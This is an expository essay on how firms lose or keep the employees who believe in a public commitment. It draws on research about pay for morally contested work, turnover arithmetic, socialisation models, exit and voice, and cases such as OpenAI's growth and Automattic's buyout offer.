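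Almost everyone offered to do the honest job in every round, and the liars and the more honest participants asked for nearly the same pay. The liars offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, and the more honest participants 62%. Participants could ask for up to 50 francs a round, so those who made no offer were refusing about 17 times the going rate for honest work. About a fifth of the more honest participants never offered to do the dishonest job, compared with 4% of the liars. The dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 francs a round more, and the gap grew over the rounds, even though those who stayed out could see what the others were earning.

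The job paid more because many people would not do it, and the extra money went disproportionately to those who minded least. If the camera firm dropped its promise and had to raise pay to fill its vacancies, the raise would probably do little to attract the people who had stayed away on principle.

In a further experiment, Florian Schneider and colleagues tried to find out whether people refuse harmful jobs to prevent the harm or to avoid doing it themselves. To separate these motives, they filled exactly four jobs in every market, with simulated workers taking any that people refused, so refusing a job prevented no harm. Workers in the harmful job had to choose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read, and to move money from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. They could give up 0.2 francs of their own to make the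 transfer smaller. A person who cared only about consequences should therefore have wanted the job, because it offered a chance to limit the damage. Participants with stronger moral concerns still offered less of their labour.

So if a firm has already broken a commitment, or seems likely to, the people best placed to restrain it from the inside may prefer not to work there, even if their absence makes things worse. But those who do take the job aren't necessarily indifferent to the harm. Workers in the harmful job chose to pay to reduce the harm more often than workers in a matching beneficial job chose to pay to increase the benefit, which surprised the researchers. They found some evidence that the higher wages had made people more generous, but were not sure of the explanation.

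Choices over a few francs in a laboratory may differ from career choices, and the participants knew that the others in the room would see their photographs next to their choices. Florian Schneider and his co-authors therefore also compared wages across Swiss industries between 2010 and 2016. Among industries they picked themselves, wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality. Among 50 industries picked by assistants who didn't know the hypothesis, the figure was between 7% and 9%. These comparisons control for workers' age, experience and other factors. But credit granting, which raters considered one of the less moral industries, may pay well for reasons unrelated to its reputation.

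### Lower pay for cleaner work

If people accept less money to work for a firm whose purpose they believe in, such firms should be able to pay less. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, looked for this effect in records of Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people in an online survey to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors of the economy seemed, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. Their main analysis covers men, because the Swedish armed forces had tested men's cognitive and other skills at enlistment, which let the researchers compare workers of similar ability.

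Workers in the sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation in other sectors. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in nearly every sector. Workers in the sustainable sectors were better educated and scored higher on the skill tests. Education and skill usually raise pay, so lower ability does not explain the gap. These workers also more often lived in places where the Green Party did well.

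The pay gap could still reflect unmeasured differences between workers. Krueger and colleagues therefore followed men who had worked in both kinds of sector, and found that the same man earned about 5% less in a sustainable sector. The gap was also about 5% when they compared different men within this group. The smaller figure therefore seems to reflect which workers they studied, not hidden differences in ability.

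They also tested whether sustainable sectors offer something else that compensates for lower pay. Wages there did not grow fast enough to make up for the gap, which was still substantial after more than ten years with the same employer, and people did not work shorter hours. Within the same industry, firms with the highest environmental ratings paid about 4% less than the others. This makes it harder to explain the whole gap by, say, oil companies sharing large profits with their staff.

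One of their findings is close to the case of a broken promise. A firm's wages were higher in years when it attracted bad publicity over its environmental, social or governance record, as the model would predict if the news had lowered the workers' θ. But throughout the study, the researchers inferred workers' values from what people were willing to accept, rather than observing them directly.

The size of the gap is also some evidence of how well a mission retains staff. If people accept 5% or 10% less pay to work for a firm, a rich rival, such as an AI developer bidding for another's researchers, could easily offer enough to make up the difference. However, a difference in average wages roughly reflects the pay needed to attract the last few workers a firm needs. The most committed might turn down far more, as the participants in Zurich did when they refused 50 francs.

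### What high pay does to the mix

In Besley and Ghatak's model, high pay can attract people who are indifferent to the mission without driving out those who care about it. Suppose that every engineer has an outside offer worth 0.125 and that the camera firm cannot tell believers from the rest, so it pays everyone the same bonus. At a bonus of 0.2, a believer with a θ of 0.4 gains 0.18 and takes the job, while an indifferent engineer would gain only 0.02 and goes elsewhere. If the firm raises the bonus to 0.5, the indifferent engineer would gain 0.125, the same as the outside offer, and may join. The believer's gain rises to 0.405.

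Low pay therefore filters for people who value the mission, because only they will accept it. High pay removes the filter. The share of believers may fall, but only because other people come in, and the firm can still have as many believers as before. A firm that wanted to keep its promise could then try to pick them out from the larger group.

Bringing motivated workers together in their own firms may be hard. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, a preliminary draft by Besley and Ghatak (2016), drops their earlier assumption that employers can see who is motivated. In this model, people work in pairs, and the firm earns nothing unless both make an effort. Under these conditions, the motivated workers never all end up together in their own firms. They work alongside selfish colleagues, and the two groups influence each other. The model also assumes that motivated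 workers dislike bonuses as such, because they would rather have their employer's trust. If that is right, the form of pay could put them off even when the amount does not, and a firm might do better to offer them a high salary than a large bonus.

The best evidence on how ambition affects a workforce comes from Zambia, where the government was recruiting for a new post of community health worker. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, used the national recruitment drive as an experiment. In some places the advertisements stressed the career that the job could lead to, and in others its value to the community. Across 48 districts, 1,585 people applied, according to *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which carried out the research.

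As common sense would suggest, the career advertisements attracted applicants who were, on average, less concerned with helping others. But the difference existed only among the less talented. The additional talented applicants the advertisements attracted cared as much about helping others as talented applicants elsewhere, and they were the ones hired. They also did the work better, making 29% more household visits and holding twice as many community meetings, according to an earlier version of the study (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2016). In the published version, Ashraf and colleagues report that child malnutrition fell by 25%.

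An employer hires only a few of those who apply, so the average applicant can be a poor guide to the average recruit. Suppose an advertisement about service draws 100 people, of whom 80 care deeply about patients, and one about careers draws 200, of whom 120 do. The career advertisement draws a smaller share of caring applicants, 60% rather than 80%, but gives the employer 40 more of them to choose from. If some of them are also the most able people in the pool, hiring on ability will bring them in. Someone who saw only the applications would wrongly conclude that ambition had crowded out concern for patients among the recruits who went on to visit the households.

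The result limits the claim that money drives believers out, but doesn't refute it for every firm. The advertisements promised a career, and some people who would welcome promotion might feel differently about a large bonus. The researchers measured general concern for others, which a person can have without minding who buys a thermal camera. Health work also brings ability and concern together, since a talented person has to look after patients well to advance. At the camera firm, the most talented salesman may be the one who closes the most orders. If the firm offered a brilliant career and hired on sales records alone, it would have no reason to expect its best recruits to be the ones who asked where the cameras were going.

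## How fast can growth and turnover replace the people who made a promise?

A firm can lose the people who made a promise even if nobody resigns over it, because staff retire, move away or take better jobs. If 13% of staff leave each year, 76% of those who were there when the firm made the promise remain after two years, and 57% after four. At 26% a year, only 30% remain after four years. Half of the original staff have left after about five years at the lower rate, and after a little over two years at the higher one.

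Actual turnover rates vary widely. The oil company that Bretz and Dreher studied lost its recruits at an average of about 7% a year over fifteen years. A firm's overall turnover rate can overstate how quickly the people who made a promise leave. If misfits leave soon after joining, as the ASA cycle implies, recent recruits account for many of the departures.

### The share of believers

Replacing the original staff does not end a commitment if their replacements believe in it too. The share of believers changes with how fast the firm grows, who leaves and whom it hires.

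A hypothetical firm has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 are believers. Each year 20% of the believers and 10% of the other staff leave, the firm grows by 50%, and 30% of the people it hires are believers. In the first year 120 believers and 40 others leave, so 840 people remain. To reach 1,500, the firm hires 660 people, 198 of them believers. It now has 678 believers, or 45% of its staff, down from 60%.

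In general, let *s* be the share of believers, *p* the exit rate among believers, *q* the exit rate among other staff, *g* the growth rate and *h* the share of believers among new hires. For each employee at the start of the year, the firm hires *H* people, where

H = g + sp + (1 − s)q

and the share of believers a year later is

[s(1 − p) + hH] / (1 + g)

If the rates stay the same, the share of believers falls to 37% in the second year and 32% in the third, and eventually settles near 27%. The number of believers keeps rising, to nearly 1,100 by the third year. A long-serving employee who counts like-minded colleagues might so notice nothing wrong, although a doubtful order is now much less likely to reach a believer.

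The share falls for two reasons. One is *dilution*, where new hires hold the commitment less often than existing staff. The other is *selective exit*, where believers here leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. (Selective exit can also raise the share, if believers leave at a lower rate.) If believers left at the same 10% rate as everyone else, the share would still fall to 48% in the first year, so dilution accounts for 12 of the 15 points lost and selective exit for about 3.

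In a firm that isn't growing, the loss is smaller, but selective exit causes a larger part of it. With equal exit rates, the share would fall from 60% to 57% in the first year. With selective exit it falls to 52.8%, so selective exit causes more than half of the loss.

| Share of believers | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% growth, believers leave faster | 60% | 45% | 37% | 32% | 27% |
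| 50% growth, equal exit | 60% | 48% | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| No growth, believers leave faster | 60% | 53% | 47% | 42% | 18% |
| No growth, equal exit | 60% | 57% | 54% | 52% | 30% |

In the long-run column, when believers leave faster, they make up 18% of the firm without growth and 27% of the growing firm, although the firm without growth has the higher share until about the ninth year. Fast growth quickly pulls the share towards the 30% found among new hires, then keeps it close to that level because recruits keep arriving. A firm that hires only to replace leavers has fewer recruits to offset the steady loss of believers.

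The share of believers a firm starts with does not affect the share it ends up with. A firm that began with 90% believers would also end at 27% if it grew at 50% and had the same exit rates and hires. Careful early hiring would delay that result by a few years.

That result depends on *h* staying fixed, which is doubtful if, as Schneider argued, interviewers favour people like themselves. Suppose the share of believers among new hires is always half the share among existing staff. The first year is the same as before, since half of 60% is 30%. Over the next two years, the share of believers in the workforce falls to 34% and then 25%. It keeps falling towards zero, because each fall also lowers the share of believers among the next year's hires.

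### OpenAI's growth

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, grew even faster than the firm in this example. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article about the resignation of the policy researcher Miles Brundage, puts OpenAI's staff at 770 in November 2023 and 1,700 nearly a year later. If nobody had left in between, about 45% of the later staff would have been there at the start. That share would fall to 39% if 13% had left, and to about a third if 26% had left.

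In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees signed a letter calling for his return. Their slogan was "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Within a year, most of the company's employees were people who had joined after the letter.

The 2023 staff could make up at most 45% of the workforce, but that figure doesn't measure what anyone believed. If recruits cared about the company's commitments as much as the 2023 staff did, growth didn't dilute support for them. But if 60% of the 2023 staff and 30% of recruits had believed in the commitments, the overall share would have fallen to 44% even if nobody had resigned. The maximum share of 2023 staff also falls as the company grows. At 3,400 employees, the 770 could make up no more than 23%.

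Brundage's own case shows why a change of colleagues might matter. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, he was worried, because its nonprofit status had helped attract him. He came round partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern and, in his view, "ultimately this is a matter of culture". Obsolete looked up everyone credited on four papers he co-wrote in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 who had worked at OpenAI at the time, five were still there when he resigned in 2024, which implies a loss of roughly 30% a year. The group is small, some people may be counted more than once, and several left together to found a rival, Anthropic, so the figure is weak evidence about turnover across OpenAI. But it suggests that few of the colleagues who had reassured Brundage were still there.

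### Adding socialisation

The arithmetic so far assumes nobody changes their mind after joining. Suppose that, in the growing firm, one in five of the indifferent staff who stay comes to believe in the promise each year. This adds 72 believers in the first year, so believers' share of the staff falls to 50% rather than 45%, and it eventually settles at about 42% rather than 27%. To keep the share at 60% in the first year, the firm would have to win over 222 of the 360 indifferent employees who stayed, or more than three in five. Socialisation can therefore slow dilution considerably, but at this rate of growth it would have to be very effective to prevent dilution altogether.

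A fixed rate of conversion is crude, because a newcomer surrounded by believers is more likely to become one. Harrison and Carroll (2021) treat the problem more fully in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, first published in 2006, using computer simulations that combine hiring, socialisation and turnover. They find that the flow of people in and out affects a culture in ways that a study of socialisation alone would miss.

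They published an early version of the model in 1991. Takahashi (髙橋, 2021) describes it in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*, a Japanese study of what helps a culture spread within an organisation. Each member has a score for how far they have absorbed the culture. The growth and turnover rates determine how many people the organisation hires, and a more selective organisation hires people with higher and more uniform scores. Training by management and contact with colleagues then change the scores, which also decay over time. Members leave either because they have absorbed too little of the culture or for unrelated reasons. Takahashi reports that, in the model, selective hiring and intensive training strengthened the culture, while the turnover rate made almost no difference.

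In the believers' model, turnover lowers the share of believers because the firm replaces them mostly with non-believers. In the simulation, the people with the lowest scores are the most likely to leave, which raises the average. Whether a commitment can survive fast turnover therefore depends on who leaves and who replaces them.

Takahashi rebuilt the model so that individual members meet one another, and recruiters meet applicants, instead of everyone responding to an average. In this version, higher turnover strengthened the culture. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score after 100 steps rose by about 3.5 points when turnover went from low to medium, and by another 2 from medium to high. Misfits left, and their replacements had already absorbed some of the culture from recruiters, who also preferred applicants with high scores.

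Growth had the opposite effect, lowering the average by about 2 points at each step from low to high. Takahashi acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that a fast-growing organisation lowers its hiring standards. That is still a reasonable worry about real firms, since one that has to fill 660 posts in a year can't be as choosy as one that has to fill 100.

Training had a threshold, so raising its intensity from low to medium added about 2 points, while raising it from medium to high added about 7. Members begin to lose some of the culture after three steps without meeting anyone with a higher score, and weak training barely keeps up with this decay. Strong training outpaces it, and members then also reinforce the culture in one another.

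Takahashi assumes that when two members meet, the one with the lower score can learn from the other, but the one with the higher score never loses anything. This assumption makes the culture sturdier than it may be in practice. At the camera firm, a clerk who always telephones buyers might give up after a year among colleagues who think the calls are a waste of time. Leaving out such losses matters more when a firm hires more newcomers.

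In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison (2002) also studied how patterns of influence develop when every member influences every other, and influence changes as two people become more or less alike. The network settled into a stable pattern even though individuals kept arriving and leaving. The pattern was more stable under high turnover when the initial strength of influence depended on people's cohorts rather than on chance.

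Carroll told LaPlante (2006), who wrote about the book for Stanford's business school, that selective hiring, socialisation by management and "alienation" had the strongest effects on whether two firms' cultures merged successfully. Alienation here means how readily people who don't fit leave of their own accord. Managers or colleagues can encourage them to go by ignoring them or giving them unpleasant work. Carroll warned managers to treat the finding with caution because it came from a theoretical model with specific assumptions.

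Managers largely control all three factors. The camera firm's managers could use them to preserve the promise through years of rapid growth, or to get rid of it if they later decided to sell to armies.

### Do newcomers really adapt?

Simulations show what would happen if people adapted to their colleagues, but not whether they do. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) measured adaptation at a medium-sized American technology company. It analysed 10.24 million emails that 601 full-time employees exchanged over five years, and staff records showing who left and whether they chose to.

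They looked at how people wrote rather than what they wrote about. Software sorted the words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. For each employee and month, the researchers compared the mix of categories in the emails sent, *O*, with the mix in the emails received, *I*. If *M* is the average of the two, the distance between them is

½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

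where Σ means adding up over all the categories. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The researchers took the negative logarithm of this distance as the employee's *cultural fit*, so a smaller distance means a better fit. An employee who never swears, among colleagues who constantly do, fits less well than one who swears as much as they do.

Newcomers did adapt, starting on average about 0.3 standard deviations below the company's mean for fit and reaching it by the end of their first year. Their fit varied widely at the start, even though the head of personnel told the researchers that the company put great weight on hiring people who fit. So either its interviewers judged fit poorly, or they were looking for something that does not appear in how people write.

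Employees whom the company forced out had never adapted much, and they drifted further from their coworkers over time. Those who chose to leave had at first adapted as well as those who stayed, but their fit began to decline about halfway through their time at the company. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the first pattern as rejection by coworkers and the second as a loss of attachment, though they could not observe the reasons directly.

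Early adaptation was about as important as initial fit. Newcomers who fitted poorly but adapted fast were less likely to lose their jobs than those who fitted well but did not adapt. A newcomer whose initial fit was one standard deviation better had a 42% lower risk of being forced out. Srivastava and colleagues estimated a reduction in the risk of leaving voluntarily that was not much smaller, at 32%, but it was not statistically significant. That estimate rests on only 56 departures, so a larger study might have found an effect.

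These results support the idea that socialisation can keep up with a steady flow of recruits, at least for habits that colleagues notice every day, but they are weaker evidence about commitments. A new clerk at the camera firm could pick up the office's jokes and swearing within a year and still not care who buys the cameras. The researchers acknowledge that people can pretend to fit in, but argue that pretending is tiring and that people tend to end the strain by changing their minds or leaving.

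The measure also compares employees with the people they currently write to. In a firm that has doubled in size, many of a newcomer's correspondents are newcomers too. The newcomers could all come to write alike, and so score well for fit, even if the firm's original culture had been completely replaced.

The decline before a voluntary departure suggests that people may become disaffected before they resign. Someone who stays for three years and follows the average pattern begins to drift away about eighteen months before leaving. If believers follow the same pattern, counting those still at the firm can overstate how many still influence their colleagues.

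### Who gets to decide

In the models so far, a firm's structure stays the same while its people change. Schneider argued that people also shape structure, and Besley and Persson (2017), in *Organizational Dynamics*, model one way this can happen. In their model, a firm's leader decides whether to make decisions centrally or leave them to managers, depending on what kind of managers the firm has.

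Suppose some of the camera firm's divisional managers prefer civilian customers and others prefer military ones, while the leader wants whichever is more profitable that year. Managers know their own customers better than the leader does, so delegating to them helps, but only if enough of them want what the leader wants. If most managers prefer civilian work, the leader lets them decide while civilian orders are more profitable, but stops trusting them and decides centrally when military orders become more profitable. The drawback of deciding centrally is that junior managers work less hard when they expect to serve under someone who would have preferred a different project.

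Junior managers join one of two camps, and more of them choose the one whose members expect to do better. Managers also enjoy seeing others in their camp succeed, which makes a larger camp more attractive. If this loyalty is strong enough, one camp eventually takes over completely.

If one kind of market is much more common than the other, the camp suited to it takes over the firm, whatever the initial mix of managers. But if the market is hard to predict, the outcome can depend on that mix. The whole firm becomes civilian-minded if the share of civilian-minded managers starts above a critical level, and the other camp takes over if it starts below. A slight difference in their first managers can therefore give two firms with the same technology and customers opposite cultures. In the believers' model with fixed hiring, by contrast, the initial mix had no lasting effect.

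Once a camp has taken over, only a large enough shift in the market will start to dislodge it, and the stronger the loyalty among managers, the larger the shift has to be. This is another possible reason why measured culture scores are stable. It differs from Van den Steen's explanation of how culture outlasts turnover, which relied on shared beliefs.

The dominant culture may not be the most profitable one for the owners. A leader who could commit the firm to years of central control could dislodge it, because the dominant camp would become less attractive to junior managers. But no leader in the model can bind future decisions, so each delegates whenever that is profitable at the time, and the culture survives. Besley and Persson call such a culture dysfunctional, though it could also keep the camera firm from supplying armies when doing so would be profitable.

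That protection depends on a firm promoting all its senior managers from within, which fast-growing firms are unlikely to do. In the model, everyone joins at the bottom, learns from the existing managers and replaces them a generation later. Besley and Persson do not let the leader hire senior managers from outside, though they suspect such hires would change a culture most effectively when the culture was close to the critical share. A firm that doubles in a year can seldom fill all its new senior posts from within. The camera firm might keep every clerk who believed in the promise and still weaken it by recruiting a few divisional heads from an arms manufacturer.

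## Who leaves when a firm changes course?

If the camera firm's new divisional heads persuade it to sell to armies, employees who believed in the promise can resign, object, or stay silent. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He called leaving *exit*, and he used *voice* for any attempt to change an organisation from within by complaint, argument or protest. He applied both ideas to a firm's customers as well as an organisation's members.

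### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways had not improved when lorries were competing with them, even for peanuts grown hundreds of miles from the coast. He concluded that the competition had made improvement less likely. The shippers who would have complained most switched to lorries, and the railways could do without their money because the state covered the losses.

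A higher price drives away the customers who valued the product least. But when quality falls, the customers who care most about quality may leave first, if they can find something better.

The same reasoning works for employees. Suppose two engineers at the camera firm earn the same salary. The first would give up $20,000 a year to avoid working for a firm that supplies armies, and the second would give up $2,000. A rival firm refuses military orders but pays $10,000 less. While the camera firm keeps its promise, both engineers stay. If it breaks the promise, the first engineer gains the equivalent of $10,000 by moving to the rival, while the second would lose $8,000. A pay cut would have the opposite effect. If the firm kept its promise but cut salaries by $5,000, an arms manufacturer offering the old salary would attract the second engineer but not the first.

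In Besley and Ghatak's model, too, employees who believe in the mission lose most when it changes. Hirschman was more concerned with how their departure affects the organisation. The people who care most about quality are also the most likely to object when it declines, so if they leave first, there is less opposition to the decline.

The argument fails if believers have nowhere better to go. If every firm in the industry sells to armies, an engineer who opposes such sales gains nothing by moving and has good reason to stay and argue. A firm may therefore lose a promise's defenders fastest when a nearby rival has made the same promise, although the rival then gains them.

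In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) tested a related idea on passengers of major American airlines. In their model, customers are more likely to complain where few firms compete. They found that passengers tweeted at airlines more when service got worse, especially where one airline dominated the local market. But tweeting has almost no downside for a passenger, while an employee who complains may annoy the person who decides on promotions.

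Believers may also stay because the leadership has given in. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, leaving has drawbacks, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy. So a firm that loses nobody may have dropped an unpopular plan before anyone resigned over it.

Hirschman used *loyalty* to mean a special attachment to an organisation, and argued that it delays exit. The believing engineer will stay for the time being if fondness for the camera firm, or the hope of changing its course, is worth more than $10,000 a year to them. That gives voice more time to work. Managers also take a threat to resign more seriously from a loyal employee than from someone who was always about to leave. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it seems least rational, which is when members could easily switch to a similar organisation.

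But loyal people who stay may achieve very little. Drawing on an account by James Thomson, a former official, Hirschman discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. According to Thomson, the administration made George Ball, a senior diplomat who doubted the war, its official devil's advocate. Ball could state his objections and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, while the policy stayed the same. Officials in this position can always justify staying by telling themselves that things would be even worse without them.

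They may be right, because resigning doesn't end a harm that affects everyone. Unlike a customer who gets rid of a bad car, an engineer who leaves the camera firm still lives in a world where it supplies militias. Hirschman saw this as a reason for people who care a great deal to stay. But not everyone is persuaded by it. In an experiment by Florian Schneider and colleagues, many participants avoided a harmful job even though refusing it prevented no harm.

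### Young firms in Silicon Valley

Hirschman relied mainly on reasoning and examples. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) measured how staff turnover changed when young technology firms abandoned their founders' ideas about how to employ people. Their research group visited 173 Silicon Valley firms, typically about six years old, in industries such as software, semiconductors and medical technology. Of these, 101 supplied usable turnover figures for at least some of the years from 1991 to 1995.

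Interviewers asked each founder what kind of organisation they had originally had in mind, and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. The researchers compared the answers on three dimensions:

- Attachment: whether people would stay for a family-like bond with the company, for interesting work, or for money.
- Control: whether the firm would rely on colleagues and culture, professional standards, formal procedures, or the boss's direct supervision.
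- Selection: whether the firm would hire for immediate skills, long-term potential, or fit with its values.

At 44% of the firms, the founder's and chief executive's answers matched on all three dimensions. At the others, one to three dimensions had changed, and turnover was higher at firms where more had changed.

Baron and colleagues analysed the square root of the turnover rate, because a few firms had very high rates that would otherwise have dominated the results. On this scale, turnover of 4% counts as 2, 9% as 3, and 16% as 4, so each step up represents a larger rise in turnover than the last. Before they controlled for anything else, each changed dimension added 0.66 to the square root. Squaring the results turns them back into ordinary rates:

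| Dimensions changed | Square root of turnover | Annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.59 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 3.25 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.91 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 4.57 | 20.9% |

Turnover was therefore about three times as high when a firm changed its model completely, a difference of 14 percentage points. The article reports a difference of 3.92 points because the researchers squared the difference between the two square roots instead of squaring each root and then subtracting. The effect was almost as large after they controlled for the firm's age, size, industry, funding and changes of chief executive.

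The kind of change also seemed to matter. Turnover was especially high at firms that gave up the "commitment" or "star" model for a mixture with no clear pattern. Founders using the commitment model hired for fit and hoped for a family feeling, while those using the star model recruited elite staff and left them largely alone. Employees at these firms had presumably joined for the arrangements that the firms then dropped. But only five firms made this change, so the evidence for this difference is much weaker than for the overall result.

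Turnover also rose when the chief executive changed, but most of that link disappeared once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes in the employment model. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, a later study of these firms, that changing the model destabilises a firm more than replacing its founder with an outside chief executive. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), a new leader alone did not significantly raise the risk that the firm would fail. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that culture scores recovered after boards dismissed chief executives. An outsider who relies on a firm's promise might therefore worry more about new rules for hiring and supervising staff than about a new chief executive.

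### Who left, and what it cost

Recent recruits usually account for many departures, but Baron and colleagues expected a change of model to drive out long-serving employees, because it disrupted the skills, values and relationships they had built up. They also considered the opposite possibility, that newcomers would join because of the firm's old reputation, find that the firm had changed, and quit.

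Baron and colleagues had no record of who left, so they looked at how long the remaining staff had been there. For each dimension of a firm's model that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with five years or more was about 4.6 points lower. These comparisons control for the firm's age, size and recent turnover. If the extra leavers had mostly been disappointed newcomers, the share of long-serving staff should not have fallen. They call the analysis exploratory, and it is indirect, but the result is consistent with Hirschman's argument if the longest-serving staff cared most about the original model.

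Higher turnover also went with slower revenue growth at the 54 firms with the necessary figures. The researchers compared firms with the same initial revenue and similar age and staff growth. The estimates imply that a firm that would otherwise have had revenue of about $16 million two years later would have had about $3 million less if its annual turnover had been ten percentage points higher. After accounting for turnover, the researchers found that changing a firm's model had no significant separate effect on revenue growth. Dropping a commitment may therefore slow a firm's growth mainly because people leave.

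Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. They did not know when each firm had changed its model, so some firms may have changed because staff were already leaving. Founders were also describing their original plans from memory. But interviewees often described changes of culture as disruptive, and never as a response to turnover. Some of the changes associated with the highest turnover, such as a move to close personal control by the boss, would also have been odd ways to persuade people to stay. The results held when the researchers controlled for layoffs, financial trouble and changes of strategy.

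An employment model is also different from a promise to outsiders. A scientist whose firm replaces professional freedom with time sheets has a worse job. The camera firm could accept military orders without changing anyone's hours, supervision or colleagues, so employees who didn't care about the promise would have no reason to object. The Silicon Valley results suggest that long-serving staff may leave when a firm abandons the arrangements they joined for, but they don't show how many would leave over a matter of conscience.

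People can also end up in a firm they never chose when another company buys their employer. Kim (2018) used US census data to compare workers who joined a firm through its purchase of a high-tech start-up with workers hired in the usual way. The acquired workers left at higher rates, and the size of the difference depended on how poorly they matched the new organisation. Firms that made several acquisitions seemed to get better at keeping these workers, so firms that change course need not all lose the same number of people.

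### Civil servants after an election

A presidential election can change the American government's aims while most of its employees keep their jobs. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) studied personnel records from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, particularly at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose views differed from the new president's.

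In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found almost no sign of political sorting in the civil service as a whole. They linked personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to find the party affiliation of almost two million people. Among political appointees, whom a president can remove at will, the share of Democrats was about 80% under Clinton and Obama but about 30% under Bush and Trump. Among career civil servants, that share barely changed with the president.

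The two results are compatible because senior career executives account for only about one in 200 of the civil-service records that Spenkuch and colleagues analysed, so a rise in their departures would hardly affect the total. When the researchers looked at this group separately, they found a significant rise in exits in the last three months of Obama's presidency. Senior officials may have more influence to lose when policy changes, and better-paid jobs to go to, which Hirschman's argument depends on.

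It is less clear that the senior officials who left were the ones who disagreed with the new president. Bolton and colleagues had estimates of each agency's views, but not of each official's. Spenkuch and colleagues had individuals' party affiliations, and found that the balance of parties among senior career executives hardly varied with the president. Some officials may have postponed retirement until the end of an administration.

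Ordinary civil servants have strong reasons to stay, because their careers are secure and a president they dislike will be gone in eight years at most. Some may also hope to influence policy from within. Spenkuch and colleagues mention that a senior diplomat, who left after the Trump administration decided to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, urged colleagues to stay for this reason. Employees of a firm that breaks a promise have no election to wait for, so more of them might leave.

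### Staying and caring less

Disagreement still affected the work of civil servants who stayed. Spenkuch and colleagues examined about 1.08 million contracts overseen by 15,187 procurement officers, who buy services and construction work for the government and monitor the suppliers. They compared each officer's results under presidents of the officer's own party with their results under other presidents, so the difference can't be explained by, say, Republicans being better at the job.

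When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns on the officer's contracts rose by about 1% of the contract's initial value, which made them about 6% larger than the average overrun. The effect came mainly from large contracts with uncertain costs, where an officer's effort probably matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late when the parties differed. These officers were not given more or harder contracts, and their promotion prospects did not change in a way that would explain the results.

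Spenkuch and colleagues suspect that morale was responsible. They used more than 5.5 million responses to the government's survey of its employees. The survey was anonymous and did not record party, so they estimated how likely each person was to be a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. People who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their department's mission when a Democrat was president. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the contracts because it relies on self-reported effort and a rough estimate of each person's politics.

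So believers may stay after a change of course but put less into their work, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts. The loss among procurement officers was far smaller than in the camera firm example, but party affiliation is only a rough measure of whether someone objects to a government's aims. An officer who dislikes the president may still want a bridge to come in on budget. The effect could be larger for someone whose firm had broken a promise they cared about.

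Even a small loss of effort could weaken a commitment if it affects the doubtful cases. If the camera firm officially keeps its promise but begins to accept orders from trading companies with obvious military connections, a clerk who used to telephone every buyer may decide that management doesn't want to know the answers and stop calling.

### Paying dissenters to leave

Some chief executives have offered employees who disagreed with them money to leave. In September 2020 Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced in *Coinbase is a mission focused company* that the company would avoid political and social causes unrelated to its business. He offered staff who wanted to leave four months' pay, or six months' if they had been there more than three years. In early October he told staff that about 60 people, or 5% of the company, had accepted.

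The software firm Basecamp lost a much larger share of its staff. In April 2021 its founders banned political discussion on internal channels and made other changes that gave employees less say, then offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. Casey Newton (2021) reported in *Inside the all-hands meeting that led to a third of Basecamp employees quitting* that about a third of its 57 employees accepted. They included the heads of design, marketing and customer support.

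In October 2024, Automattic, the company behind the website service WordPress.com, offered to pay employees to leave if they disagreed with the conduct of its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, who was in a public dispute with a rival company, WP Engine. They would receive $30,000 or six months' pay, whichever was more, but they had to leave at once and the company would not rehire them. Mullenweg wrote in his post *Automattic Alignment* that 159 people, 8.4% of the staff, had taken the offer.

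These offers reveal disagreement better than ordinary resignations do. People resign over months or years for many reasons, such as a partner's job in another city, and few explain themselves in public. An offer like Automattic's gives everyone the same choice at the same time, with a deadline. Because it pays people to leave, it can also draw out those who disagree but would otherwise have stayed because they had no other job. Refusals are informative too, since those who stay have turned down months of pay.

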